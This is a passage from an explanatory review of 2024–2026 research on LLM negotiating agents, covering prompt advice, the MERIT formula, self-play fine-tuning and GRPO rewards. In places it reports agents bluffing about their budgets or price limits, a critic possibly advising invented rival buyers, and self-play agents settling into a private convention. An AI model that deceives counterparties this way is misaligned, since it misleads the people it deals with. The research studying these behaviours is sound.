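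| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 99.8% | $6.10 | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule | 67.1% | $40.60 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula | 99.8% | $19.60 | 1.78 |

The formula raised all three buyers' profits, and they still closed at least 99 percent of their deals. It also raised GPT-5.1's MERIT score from 2.00 to 2.13 with reasoning mode on. Without the formula, these buyers had demanded too little, so they could demand more without losing the seller. The available surplus averaged about $77, based on the budgets and costs listed for the preferred product in each category. GPT-5.1 obtained about 29 percent of it with the ordinary prompt and 40 percent with the formula.

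Sonnet 4.5 could have asked for much more when using the formula. With the fixed schedule, it made twice as much money, even though it failed to reach agreement in a third of its negotiations. In single-product tests, the schedule also earned higher MERIT scores than the formula for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, although Oh and colleagues describe the formula as consistently better than both alternatives. The formula favored agreement, which made these buyers reliable but may have kept them from getting better terms.

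The schedule's deal rates also ranged from 5 percent for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to 77 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, although every buyer faced the same seller with the same rule for its offers. The wording of the messages may explain some of this difference. If so, a test of how hard an agent should bargain also has to consider how the agent words its messages.

The weights in the formula may matter less than the instruction to think about the seller. In ten dialogues with GPT-4o as the buyer, 21 of the 82 sentences in its private reasoning were about the seller's costs, profits or next move when it had the formula, compared with 1 of 48 with the ordinary prompt. Oh and colleagues then gave a Gemini model dialogues from formula-guided buyers and had it write general instructions. These told the buyer to estimate the seller's lowest price, judge how flexible the seller was, and consider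 how the seller would react to the next offer.

This method is close to Fu's, since one model again read finished negotiations and wrote advice. In single-product tests against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, GPT-4o scored 1.64 with the advice but no formula, 1.61 with the formula, and 1.12 with neither. The advice was thus at least as useful as the formula, even though it contained no weights from the survey.

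### Reading and removing the advice

A developer can read advice in a prompt before a model acts on it. If a critic tells a seller to mention other interested buyers who don't exist, the developer can delete that line and leave the rest. Removing all the advice and transcripts restores the original negotiator exactly, because its weights never changed. Developers can also undo reinforcement learning by returning to a copy of the model saved before training. But they can't easily remove one bad habit, such as repeating a demand, and keep the rest of what the model learned, because reinforcement learning spreads its changes across many unlabeled weights.

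A developer still cannot fully predict the model's behavior from the prompt. In Fu's experiments, the prompt also contained every earlier game, and the player may have copied its own past behavior as much as it followed the advice. The invented production costs appeared in a seller's message, although the critic had not suggested them. A developer would therefore need to remove individual suggestions or transcripts and retest the negotiator to find out which ones change its demands.

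The drawback of this control, Bergemann and colleagues argue, is that methods which leave the weights unchanged can improve a negotiator only as far as the base model's strategic reasoning allows. The models that misunderstood the balloon game or ignored their advice are extreme examples of this limit.

### Advice from one rival, used on another

Advice collected against one opponent may not work against another. In Fu's study, the rival was GPT-3.5 Turbo in every round, and it kept no memory of earlier rounds. The advised player could therefore learn that model's weaknesses, much as the 2017 agents learned those of their fixed partner. However, it was harder for the two players to develop a shared convention, because only one of them could build on past rounds.

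Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested a Fu-style player against a more difficult opponent. The two repeatedly bargained over an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth at most 63 to the buyer. The opponent used past games to predict the Fu-style player's replies, and chose each message from five candidates by a planning method similar to the 2017 rollouts. It consistently did better than the Fu-style player. But the Fu-style player was still receiving advice about this opponent, so the test does not show how well advice about one opponent works against a new one.

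Liu and colleagues also tested seven prompts against one another, including ones that told the model to be cunning, desperate or concerned with fairness. No prompt was best against every opponent. Memory alone did not reliably help either. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 games in a row and could see the earlier ones, their results in the last five games were mostly the same as in the first five.

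The MERIT formula has worked with two sellers, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, although the researchers used different buyers with each. Even without advice, results depended on which models were paired. In the 2025 study, most models closed more deals with opponents from their own family, and the two Gemini models did so in every market.

The best test with a new partner in this work comes from Oh and colleagues, who fine-tuned the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on dialogues that people had preferred. The sellers in those dialogues were GPT and Gemini models, and the fine-tuned buyer was then tested against DeepSeek-V3.2. In negotiations over several products, its deal rate was 93 percent, compared with 65 percent for the untrained model and 87 percent for the untrained model with the formula. With a single product, fine-tuning made almost no difference. *Instructing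 LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also tests a trained buyer against sellers that were not used in its training.

None of these studies tested a model against one rival using advice it had collected against another. The experiment would be simple, because the advice is text that a researcher can copy into a new game. It would also be cheap. Fu and colleagues paid about $120 for 500 rounds of negotiation with GPT-4, the most expensive model they used.

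## 2024 to 2026: fine-tuning on selected self-play games

Researchers can also fine-tune the model to imitate finished negotiations that went well, instead of using a critic's comments. Liao and colleagues did this repeatedly with GPT-3.5 in the 2017 game of books, hats and balls. The model became much better at reaching agreement, both with copies of itself and with people, but its deals were hardly any better than before.

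Bergemann and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate self-play games, then added reinforcement learning. Imitation made the agents hold out for better prices, and reinforcement learning made them concede again.

### The training loop

Each round of Liao and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. The copies have the same weights, but each sees only its own point values.
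2. The program saves every game twice, once from each player's side, with that player's reward.
3. It averages the 1,000 rewards and keeps the dialogues that scored above the average.
4. The model trains to imitate those dialogues, and the new version plays the next 500 games.

The researchers ran up to ten rounds of this method, called filtered behavior cloning. It uses the rewards more crudely than REINFORCE, which trained the 2017 agents, because a dialogue just above the average counts as much as a perfect one and a discarded dialogue has no effect. The model is never trained against bad moves, which become rarer only because the examples contain fewer of them.

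The threshold also rises as the model improves. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.4 points, so any deal that gave a player at least 1 point was above average. The first round therefore trained the model to agree on almost any terms. Later, when the average was close to 6, a player needed at least 6 points for its side of the game to be kept for training.

### What the filter keeps

Liao and colleagues trained separate models for the cooperative game (λ = 1), the ordinary semi-competitive game (λ = 0) and the strictly competitive game (λ = −1), where λ is the weight on the other player's score. The invented games below show which sides of a negotiation each version would keep.

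| Game | Points for A and B | Cooperative | Semi-competitive | Strictly competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 3 | Both sides | A | A |
| 2 | 7 and 7 | Both sides | Both sides | Both sides |
| 3 | 5 and 2 | Neither | A | A |
| 4 | No deal | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In the cooperative version, both players receive the total, so the filter keeps both sides of a game or neither. In game 1, the model also learns from B, who took 3 points so that A could have 9. The semi-competitive filter drops B's side of that game. The same filter keeps A's side of game 3 because A's 5 points are above the average of 4.1, even though the deal wasted many points.

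Under strict competition, only the difference between the two players' scores matters, so winning 5–2 is as good as winning 8–5. An even split and a failed negotiation both earn zero. Zero is always the average, so the basic rule would discard both. Too few games had positive rewards for training on those alone, so Liao and colleagues also kept the even splits.

The new model plays both sides in the next round. If it has learned to demand too much, both sides do so, the talks fail, and those games drop out of the next set of examples. The 2017 training lacked this check because the partner was fixed.

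### Scores with copies and with people

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 1,175 games against the cooperative and semi-competitive models. In the semi-competitive game, they earned 20 cents per point, so refusing a 5-point deal cost them a dollar, probably far more than the workers in 2017 lost by walking away.

| | Cooperative, before | Cooperative, after | Semi-competitive, before | Semi-competitive, after |
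|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Score with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Deal rate with a copy | 6.8% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Deal rate with people | 32.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Pareto-optimal games with a copy | 5.8% | 89.6% | 2.2% | 46.0% |
| Pareto-optimal games with people | 16.3% | 38.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |

The cooperative scores are totals for both players, and the best possible average is 15. In the semi-competitive game, the best possible average in self-play is 7.5.

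These gains look very large partly because GPT-3.5 played so badly at first. It made up items, got its own values wrong and submitted proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative one without fine-tuning on self-play games.

The semi-competitive model's average score rose almost entirely because it closed more deals. Dividing its average score with people by its deal rate gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 afterwards. When it played a copy of itself, the figure stayed at about 6. Liao and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.04) between the score and the number of training rounds in games with people that ended in a deal.

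Reward training in 2017 had the opposite effect: the agent got better terms but made fewer deals with people. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. The 2017 imitation agent already reached a deal in 88 percent of its negotiations with the simulated partner, so any large further gain had to come from better terms. GPT-3.5 reached a deal in 7 percent, so it could improve a lot by agreeing to any reasonable terms.

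The cooperative model also shows that more self-play can make an agent worse with people. Its score with them peaked at 11.6 and then declined before the tenth round. Its 64 percent deal rate with people was measured after that round, and at that rate even perfect deals would have averaged only about 9.6 points per game (0.64 × 15). With a copy of itself, the model still reached a deal in 91 percent of games, and nearly all of those deals were Pareto-optimal.

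Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples worked about as well as the ten rounds. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from the 2017 dataset, and it averaged 4.8 points with people in the semi-competitive game. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When the starting examples came from GPT-4 instead, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and fell to 3.6 in the third.

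### Shorter and longer conversations

The semi-competitive model's dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words, while the cooperative model's became much longer and their vocabulary held steady or grew.

Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative players benefit from telling each other everything, and they often saw these players list their exact point values. In the semi-competitive game, long arguments were more likely to go wrong and end without a deal, so the filter removed them. People playing with the cooperative model sometimes didn't read its long messages to the end and then submitted a proposal that didn't match.

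Neither model drifted into the garbled English of 2017. GPT-3.5 started with a far better command of English, and ten rounds may have been too few for serious drift. The semi-competitive model still reached deals with people despite its narrower vocabulary.

The models also contradicted themselves less. GPT-4 checked each message for false claims about the player's values, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement. The share of messages with at least one of these problems fell from 27 to 6 percent in the semi-competitive game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative one. The researchers checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 92 percent of them. They contrast the drop with the deception that appeared in 2017. But the measure combines lies with simple mistakes, so it can't show how much more honest the models became.

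### A private convention

At the end of the game, each player is supposed to write down the items it will receive. The model trained under strict competition learned to write down the items the other player should receive, which worked only when it played against a copy of itself.

Suppose two copies agree that A will take two of three books and B will take one. A writes "one" and B writes "two". The proposals still add up to three, so the program accepts them, although it gives each player the other's share. A person in B's place would write "one", the total would be two, and the deal would fail.

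In preliminary tests, the model failed to reach agreement with people about 95 percent of the time, and it did not improve against GPT-4 either, though its deal rate with its own copy kept rising. Liao and colleagues trace its habit of reversing proposals to the small number of successful early games. If several of those games happened to contain reversed proposals, the model would learn to reverse them, and so would its copy. An agent trained with a fixed partner that filled in the form correctly could not have benefited from this habit.

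### Learning to hold out from DeepSeek-R1

Bergemann and colleagues trained two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B (named for their size in billions of weights), to haggle over consumer goods. The seller posts a price, and the two sides then take turns for up to ten rounds, sending free-text messages and formal offers separately. In about a third of the scenarios, no price would benefit both sides.

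The training examples came from negotiations in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. The researchers filtered these negotiations and split them into single turns, and each Qwen model learned to write the next turn from the conversation so far. They ran this process once, while Liao and colleagues used repeated rounds, and the Qwen models imitated DeepSeek-R1's self-play instead of their own.

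In the second stage, the researchers trained each Qwen model by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed fixed. They tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model not used in training. The table covers the 400 test scenarios in which a surplus existed. Each pair of figures gives the result against GPT-4.1, then o3-mini. The last column is the deal rate times the surplus share, which approximates the average share when failed talks count as zero.

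| Model and role | Stage | Deal rate | Surplus share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | Untrained | 70.0% / 66.8% | 22.4% / 11.2% | 16% / 7% |
| | Imitation | 86.3% / 79.3% | 40.8% / 36.1% | 35% / 29% |
| | Reinforcement | 69.8% / 69.5% | 20.4% / 11.6% | 14% / 8% |
| 8B seller | Untrained | 80.0% / 70.3% | 32.5% / 24.8% | 26% / 17% |
| | Imitation | 70.3% / 56.5% | 60.6% / 64.8% | 43% / 37% |
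| | Reinforcement | 78.3% / 68.5% | 31.7% / 26.1% | 25% / 18% |
| 14B buyer | Untrained | 97.3% / 95.3% | 23.3% / 13.0% | 23% / 12% |
| | Imitation | 71.8% / 64.3% | 44.8% / 36.8% | 32% / 24% |
| | Reinforcement | 95.5% / 93.5% | 22.0% / 13.0% | 21% / 12% |
| 14B seller | Untrained | 97.3% / 94.5% | 39.4% / 33.2% | 38% / 31% |
| | Imitation | 49.3% / 41.0% | 58.0% / 61.0% | 29% / 25% |
| | Reinforcement | 99.0% / 95.5% | 40.2% / 37.8% | 40% / 36% |

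Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases, and more than doubled it for buyers facing o3-mini, but most of the agents also closed fewer deals. The 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 percent, which outweighed its better prices. The other three agents earned a larger average share than before, even with failed deals counted as zero. The 8B buyer improved in both surplus share and deal rate, probably because the untrained model was so weak that it first had to learn to negotiate coherently.

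The imitation-trained buyers also bargained more evenly across cheap and expensive goods. In the fifth of scenarios where its maximum price was lowest, the 8B buyer obtained 1.8 percent of the surplus against o3-mini before imitation training and 31.5 percent after. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to scale their demands to an item's value instead of memorizing prices. Reinforcement learning removed this improvement as well.

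A seller can demand more without losing so many deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of five untrained models under the same rules, and OpenAI's o3 made the highest opening demands as a seller, at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It still had the highest deal rate among the sellers, 95.6 percent, and the highest surplus share, 77 percent, because it lowered its price quickly enough to close. The 14B seller had learned to hold out for a higher price but hadn't learned when to concede.

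### How GRPO scores a negotiation

The reinforcement stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. The agent plays the same scenario several times, and the program scores each attempt relative to the group's average. Many earlier methods instead train a second network to estimate how good a result is.

Bergemann and colleagues had the agent negotiate each scenario eight times, with the same item and reservation prices. If game *g* earns reward *Rᵍ*, its advantage is

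*Âᵍ* = (*Rᵍ* − *R̄*) / (σ + 0.0001)

Here *R̄* is the average of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average. The small constant prevents division by zero when all eight rewards are equal. As in REINFORCE, a positive value makes the agent's words more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The algorithm limits how much a single update can change the model, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to the imitation-trained version.

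Comparing games within a scenario helps in bargaining because some scenarios are much harder than others. The running average used in 2017 would reward an agent for an easy scenario and penalize it for a hard one, however well it played.

Suppose the agent accepts a poor deal in six of the eight games and receives 0.2 in each. In the other two, it holds out for a better price, but the talks fail and it receives nothing. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.087. Each poor deal has an advantage of (0.2 − 0.15)/0.087, or about +0.58, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.15)/0.087, or about −1.73. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to concede and less likely to hold out.

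The result would be different if holding out had worked. The next table gives the advantages when a successful hold-out earns 0.6.

| Result of the two hold-outs | Each cheap deal | The two hold-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | +0.58 | −1.73 and −1.73 |
| One succeeds | −0.16 | +2.40 and −1.44 |
| Both succeed | −0.58 | +1.73 and +1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation can tilt the update against holding out. When both attempts to hold out fail, each earns 0.2 less than a cheap deal, and when both succeed, each earns 0.4 more. After the division, though, the advantages are the same size, −1.73 for each failure and +1.73 for each success. If holding out succeeds 40 percent of the time, it earns 0.24 on average, compared with 0.2 for the cheap deal. But the two attempts' combined advantage averages about −0.23, so training would make holding out less likely even though it earns more.

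### Why the agents went back to conceding

After reinforcement learning, the 14B seller closed 99.0 percent of its deals with GPT-4.1 and obtained 40.2 percent of the surplus, almost exactly the same as before any training. Most of the other results were also within about two percentage points of the untrained model's.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward:

*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

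Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first two reward the agent for writing commands that the program can read and run. The consistency term falls if the agent accepts a worse offer than one it has refused, or makes a worse offer than one its partner has refused. The surplus share counts as zero if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a price beyond its own limit.

In one of their scenarios, a seller needs at least $1,100 for a laptop and the buyer can pay at most $850. The seller should walk away, which earns a surplus reward of zero. Selling for $850 would lose $250 but also earn zero, so the surplus reward does not distinguish a sensible refusal from an irrational sale. The sale could also receive the full consistency reward. In Bergemann and colleagues' account, the agent learns to close deals because only a deal can earn a reward.

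The 8B seller's results fit this explanation. In scenarios with no surplus, the untrained model sold at a loss to o3-mini 4.0 percent of the time. Imitation reduced this to 0.25 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5 percent. The 14B seller almost never made such sales at any stage, so a larger or better pretrained model may not need the reward to discourage them.

A general preference for closing deals doesn't fully explain the results in scenarios where a good deal was possible, because holding out earned more. Three of the four imitation-trained agents had a higher average share than their reinforcement-trained successors, against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Reinforcement learning thus reduced their average share, which the last term of the reward measures. Only the 14B seller gained, because it had been losing half its deals.

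The other terms may have contributed. An agent that accepts the first offer can't lose part of its consistency reward by refusing one offer and later accepting a worse one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also have discouraged holding out for a better offer, as in the invented example. Testing the same reward without that division, or without the consistency term, would help separate these causes.

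Bergemann and colleagues suggest explicitly penalizing deals beyond the agent's limit, using more varied opponents, and training the agent to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the opposite outcome with a different reward. Its trained buyer obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger models.

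### Why GPT-4.1 stayed fixed

Bergemann and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, instead of a second Qwen model that was also learning, partly because this makes the rewards easier to interpret. If both models are learning and the agent's reward rises, the agent may have improved or its partner may have become worse. Two learners can also adapt to each other and settle into a useless pattern, such as Liao and colleagues' reversed proposals. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, joint self-play ended in a one-sided pattern in which the two sides together did worse than before training. GPT-4.1 was also a capable bargainer from the start, so large concessions from the opponent were less likely than in 2017.

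Training against a fixed opponent can still teach agents habits that work only against that opponent. The results against o3-mini are reassuring, because both the gains from imitation and their later loss appeared there too. The agents seem to have learned a general tendency to hold out and then one to concede. But o3-mini is only one other model, from the same company, and the reinforcement-trained agents had little improvement left to transfer.

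The penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model was meant to preserve the agent's language, but the published results measure deals and prices, not wording. One programming error shows how a reward can affect words unrelated to bargaining. When a negotiation became too long for the model to process, the program ended it, gave it a reward of zero and filled in a placeholder for the agent's reply, which in an early version was the double quotation mark. Training would have made the model less likely to use quotation marks late in a conversation because they appeared in games that scored zero. The researchers replaced the placeholder with a symbol that the model never writes.

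Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, checked the wording more closely. They trained Gemma 4 sellers of four sizes with GRPO, without an imitation stage. The contracts covered seven to ten terms, and the reward was the contract's value to the seller, or −0.3 if there was no deal. The larger sellers became more demanding, although such a penalty might be expected to make them concede even more. At the lower of the two main learning rates (the size of each update), the 12B and 31B sellers got better contracts, and buyers lost about nine-tenths of what the sellers gained. At three times that rate, the 12B seller named specific terms in its first message in 77 percent of negotiations, up from 2 percent. The tasks, models and rewards all differ from Bergemann and colleagues', so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

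Tabacof and Joglekar also trained their smallest seller at ten times the lower rate. Its average score rose, but its language deteriorated. More than 90 percent of its messages contained fragments of the computer code for its offer, and over half began with "I appreciate". Its score improved mostly against a GPT buyer, from the same family as the buyers it had trained with, and much less against Claude Sonnet 5.

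## 2026: reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent

In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning had made their agents concede again. The same month, another group reported the opposite in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their buyer also trained with GRPO against a fixed opponent, but it learned to open with very low offers and still closed most of its deals. The researchers credit its later gains to persuasion, but their evidence fits a simpler explanation at least as well: the buyer got better at choosing what price to offer.

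### The buyer and its reward

The buyer and seller started as copies of the same ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The buyer was trained without an imitation stage, and the seller's weights stayed fixed. They haggled over products from a record of Amazon prices, with 802 products used for training and 128 for testing. The buyer had a private budget, the seller had a private cost, and each could send at most six messages.

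A program intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost. Without this check, the buyer might have learned to exploit a seller that lost track of its limit, as language models sometimes do. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of models not trained for the task, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of the scenarios where no price suited both sides.

If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on price *P*, the buyer's reward is

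*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

When a surplus exists, the buyer's reward is its share of that surplus. A failed negotiation earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1.

One of the test products is a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer can spend $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. A price of $30 saves the buyer $26 and earns 26/32.76, or about 0.79. Paying the full $56 earns nothing, the same as walking away.

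For some products, the seller's cost *C* is above the buyer's budget *B*. The researchers describe the reward for buying one of these as a graded penalty between −1 and 0, but their formula always gives −1. The price is at least *C*, so the buyer overspends by at least *C* − *B*, and the program raises any reward below −1 to −1. The buyer therefore has a strong reason to refuse a bad deal, which Bergemann and colleagues' surplus reward did not provide.

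### Four phases of training

In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and its weights were then updated. After 60 iterations, it had completed about 30,700 negotiations with the same seller. The researchers divide its development into four phases.

Before training, the buyer opened close to its full budget and exceeded that budget in about one in ten test negotiations. It stopped overspending within the first few iterations. Its opening offers also dropped sharply during the first 12 iterations because cheaper deals earned more reward.

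Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer's offers became too low for the seller, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. Conversations grew longer as the buyer insisted and the seller refused. The average reward leveled off, since better prices can offset lost deals.

From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered, because the training partner refused often enough to correct the buyer. The 2017 agents never had this phase in training because their simulated partner kept giving in.

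From iteration 30 to 60, the opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed near 90 percent. The researchers see advanced persuasion in this phase.

The cologne negotiation illustrates the change. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, which left the buyer with none of the surplus.

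The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was only $23.24. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the seller then accepted the buyer's final offer of $30. The seller had already named that price in its first reply, so the $10 opening seems to be the main reason the buyer got it.

### Results with a familiar seller and a new one

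The researchers tested the buyer on products it had not seen, first against the Qwen3 seller from training and then against GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

| Buyer | Seller | Reward | Deal rate | Reported surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.01 | 73.4% | 0.24 |
| Trained Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Qwen3 | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.44 |
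| Untrained Qwen3 | GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 60.5% | 0.04 |
| Trained Qwen3 | GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 91.4% | 0.18 |

The trained buyer earned almost twice as much as GPT-5.4 against the Qwen3 seller, with the same deal rate. But the comparison heavily favors the trained buyer because it had already negotiated with this seller tens of thousands of times, though over different products, while GPT-5.4 had no such practice.

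The results with the GPT-5.4 seller are a better test of general skill, but one of the columns can't be what the researchers say it is. They define the surplus share as an average over completed deals, while the reward counts failures as zero. A quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations fail, so if its share is 0.41, its reward should be about 0.31. But the appendix gives both as 0.4081 with a standard error of 0.0208, so they are almost certainly the same quantity printed twice.

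The other rows suggest that the definition of the share is wrong. In its reasoning mode, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 has a reported share of 0.130 and exceeded its budget in 0.8 percent of negotiations, with a one-point penalty each time. Subtracting 0.008 from 0.130 gives 0.122, which is exactly its reward. That works only if the share already counts failed talks as zero. The training curves also suggest this, because the reported share dipped when deals collapsed, and an average over completed deals would not necessarily have dipped.

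If so, the rewards in the table are correct, and the share in completed deals was about 0.54 for the trained buyer (0.41/0.75) and 0.20 for GPT-5.4 (0.18/0.914). If both columns instead leave out failed talks, the true average rewards would be about 0.31 and 0.17, so the trained buyer would still have the higher average.

Some of what the trained buyer learned carried over to an unfamiliar model. Its reward fell by nearly half when GPT-5.4 was the seller, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more than half, which suggests that both fell because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller than Qwen3. The deal rate is more worrying because it dropped by 17 percentage points for the trained buyer and hardly moved for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer's demands therefore seem partly fitted to the seller it practiced with.

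With the Qwen3 seller, the trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 came entirely at the seller's expense. If the surplus in each negotiation is counted as 1, the two sides together averaged 0.92 with either buyer, but the seller got about 0.15 with the trained buyer and 0.52 with GPT-5.4. With the GPT-5.4 seller, lost deals also reduced the total, which was 0.75 with the trained buyer and 0.91 with the GPT-5.4 buyer. The seller got 0.34 with the trained buyer and 0.73 with the GPT-5.4 buyer, so it lost more than the trained buyer gained.

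The researchers also instructed the Qwen3 seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. The trained buyer earned average rewards of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 with these sellers, more than any other model. The size of its lead is less certain, because the main text gives GPT-5.4 a reward of 0.13 with the insulting seller and the appendix gives 0.23. These tests changed the seller's instructions but not its weights, so they are weak evidence of how the buyer would do with other models, and nobody tested it with people.

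### A seller with several buyers

In July 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller against the April buyer (*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). They froze the buyer after its 60th iteration and had three copies of it compete for one product. The seller started as the same untrained Qwen3 model as the buyer.

Each buyer bargained in a private channel and couldn't see the others. In random order, one had a budget of 40 to 55 percent of the list price, another 65 to 80 percent, and the third 100 to 115 percent. The seller could send seven messages in all and no more than three to any buyer, so it had to decide whom to pursue. The program set every opening offer at 25 to 30 percent of the list price to hide the buyers' budgets.

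The seller's reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, with a maximum of 1. This fraction is not the seller's share of the surplus, because a buyer's budget can be above or below the list price. The seller earned 0 if the negotiation failed and −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost or broke the format.

The seller learned in a different order from the buyer. In the first 12 steps, it mostly learned to stop selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of its negotiations. Until about step 30, it closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. It began to hold out for higher prices only after that, and by step 72 it was taking about 68 percent of the gap between cost and list price.

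Liu and colleagues tested it with the same kind of buyers on new products, and then in a changed market. The second test had five buyers, nine messages, budgets from 40 to 115 percent of the list price, and no control over opening offers.

| Seller | Buyers | Reward | Deal rate | Fraction of gap, in deals | Deals with the highest-budget buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | Three | 0.58 | 82.8% | 0.70 | 99.5% |
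| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | Three | 0.12 | 68.0% | 0.18 | 38.2% |
| Trained Qwen3 | Five | 0.54 | 70.7% | 0.77 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | Five | 0.40 | 95.1% | 0.42 | 46.5% |

The researchers attribute the 99.5 percent to messages that draw out subtle clues about each buyer's budget, but demanding a high price would produce much the same result. In one example, a stroller organizer costs the seller $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99. The middle buyer can pay at most 80 percent of the list price, or $27.99. A seller that takes 70 percent of the gap between cost and list price charges about $30.12, which only the highest-budget buyer can afford. The seller can find that buyer by refusing every lower offer, without working out anyone's budget.

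In the changed market, the trained seller still earned the highest reward, but its hard demands again led to more lost deals, 29 percent compared with 5 percent for GPT-5.1. The five buyers all came from the April buyer's own training run, saved at iteration 50, 60 or 70, so they were more familiar than they might sound.

The April buyer had learned to win against a yielding seller, and it did poorly against one trained to exploit it. In the stroller example, it had a budget of $38.37 and raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50 because the seller kept asking for the list price. That left it with 30 percent of the surplus.

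### Persuasion or prices?

The April study's case for persuasion rests on what happened after iteration 30, when the buyer demanded more, the deal rate held, and conversations grew longer. The researchers interpret this as the buyer persuading the seller to accept less. But their appendix separates conversations where a deal was possible from those where it wasn't. When a deal was possible, conversations were longest around iteration 20 and then settled at a shorter length. When a deal was impossible, they stayed longer, so the late increase may have come mostly from conversations in which persuasion couldn't have produced a deal.

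Neither study separates the effect of the buyer's wording from that of its offers. A researcher could do this by letting the trained buyer choose its prices but replacing each message with a bare statement of the offer. If the seller still agreed about 90 percent of the time, the prices would explain the result. The buyer might have learned how low to open with this seller and how quickly to raise its offer within six messages, without improving its arguments. Extreme opening prices followed by quick concessions also worked for o3 as a seller in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

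The printed messages look more like a formula than a developing argument. The trained buyer sends seven messages in the cologne negotiation and the first two turns of the stroller negotiation, and it calls its offer fair in five of them. None of the seven gives a reason specific to the product, such as a flaw or a cheaper alternative. The buyer also tells the cologne seller that $25 is "still under my budget", which a careful negotiator would not reveal.

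The buyer's $10 opening for the cologne also closely follows its prompt, which includes a sample message from a buyer who pleads a tight budget and asks to pay $10 for an apple listed at $15. The trained buyer made the same plea and named the same price for a $70 cologne. The untrained buyer had the same sample in its prompt but opened at $50, so training may have taught the model to rely on the sample.

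The July seller was just as repetitive. It told one buyer that it couldn't accept less than the list price, told the next that it couldn't go below $34.99, and later accepted $32.50. The April buyer also claimed that it couldn't go above $30 when it had $56 to spend. The untrained buyer had stated its limit truthfully and got a worse deal as a result. These rewards give no credit for honesty, so they don't discourage a bluff that works. Neither study counts how often the agents bluffed.

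The wording may still have had an effect, since a short, firm claim can influence a language model even if it is always the same claim. In its private reasoning, the cologne seller gave the buyer's supposed limit as one reason for accepting $30. The seller told to refuse almost everything made a deal with the trained buyer 40 percent of the time and with GPT-5.4 only 7 percent of the time, although the trained buyer's prices may explain the difference. In Oh and colleagues' tests, buyers that followed the same schedule of offers had very different deal rates.

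The messages in the printed examples remained fluent English, although neither study penalized the agents for moving away from the original model. Neither study measured language drift. It probably helped that the fixed partners had to understand the messages and that the format was strict.

### Why one agent hardened and the other softened

Failed talks earned no surplus reward in either April study, so that feature can't explain why their results went in opposite directions. The studies differed in several ways.

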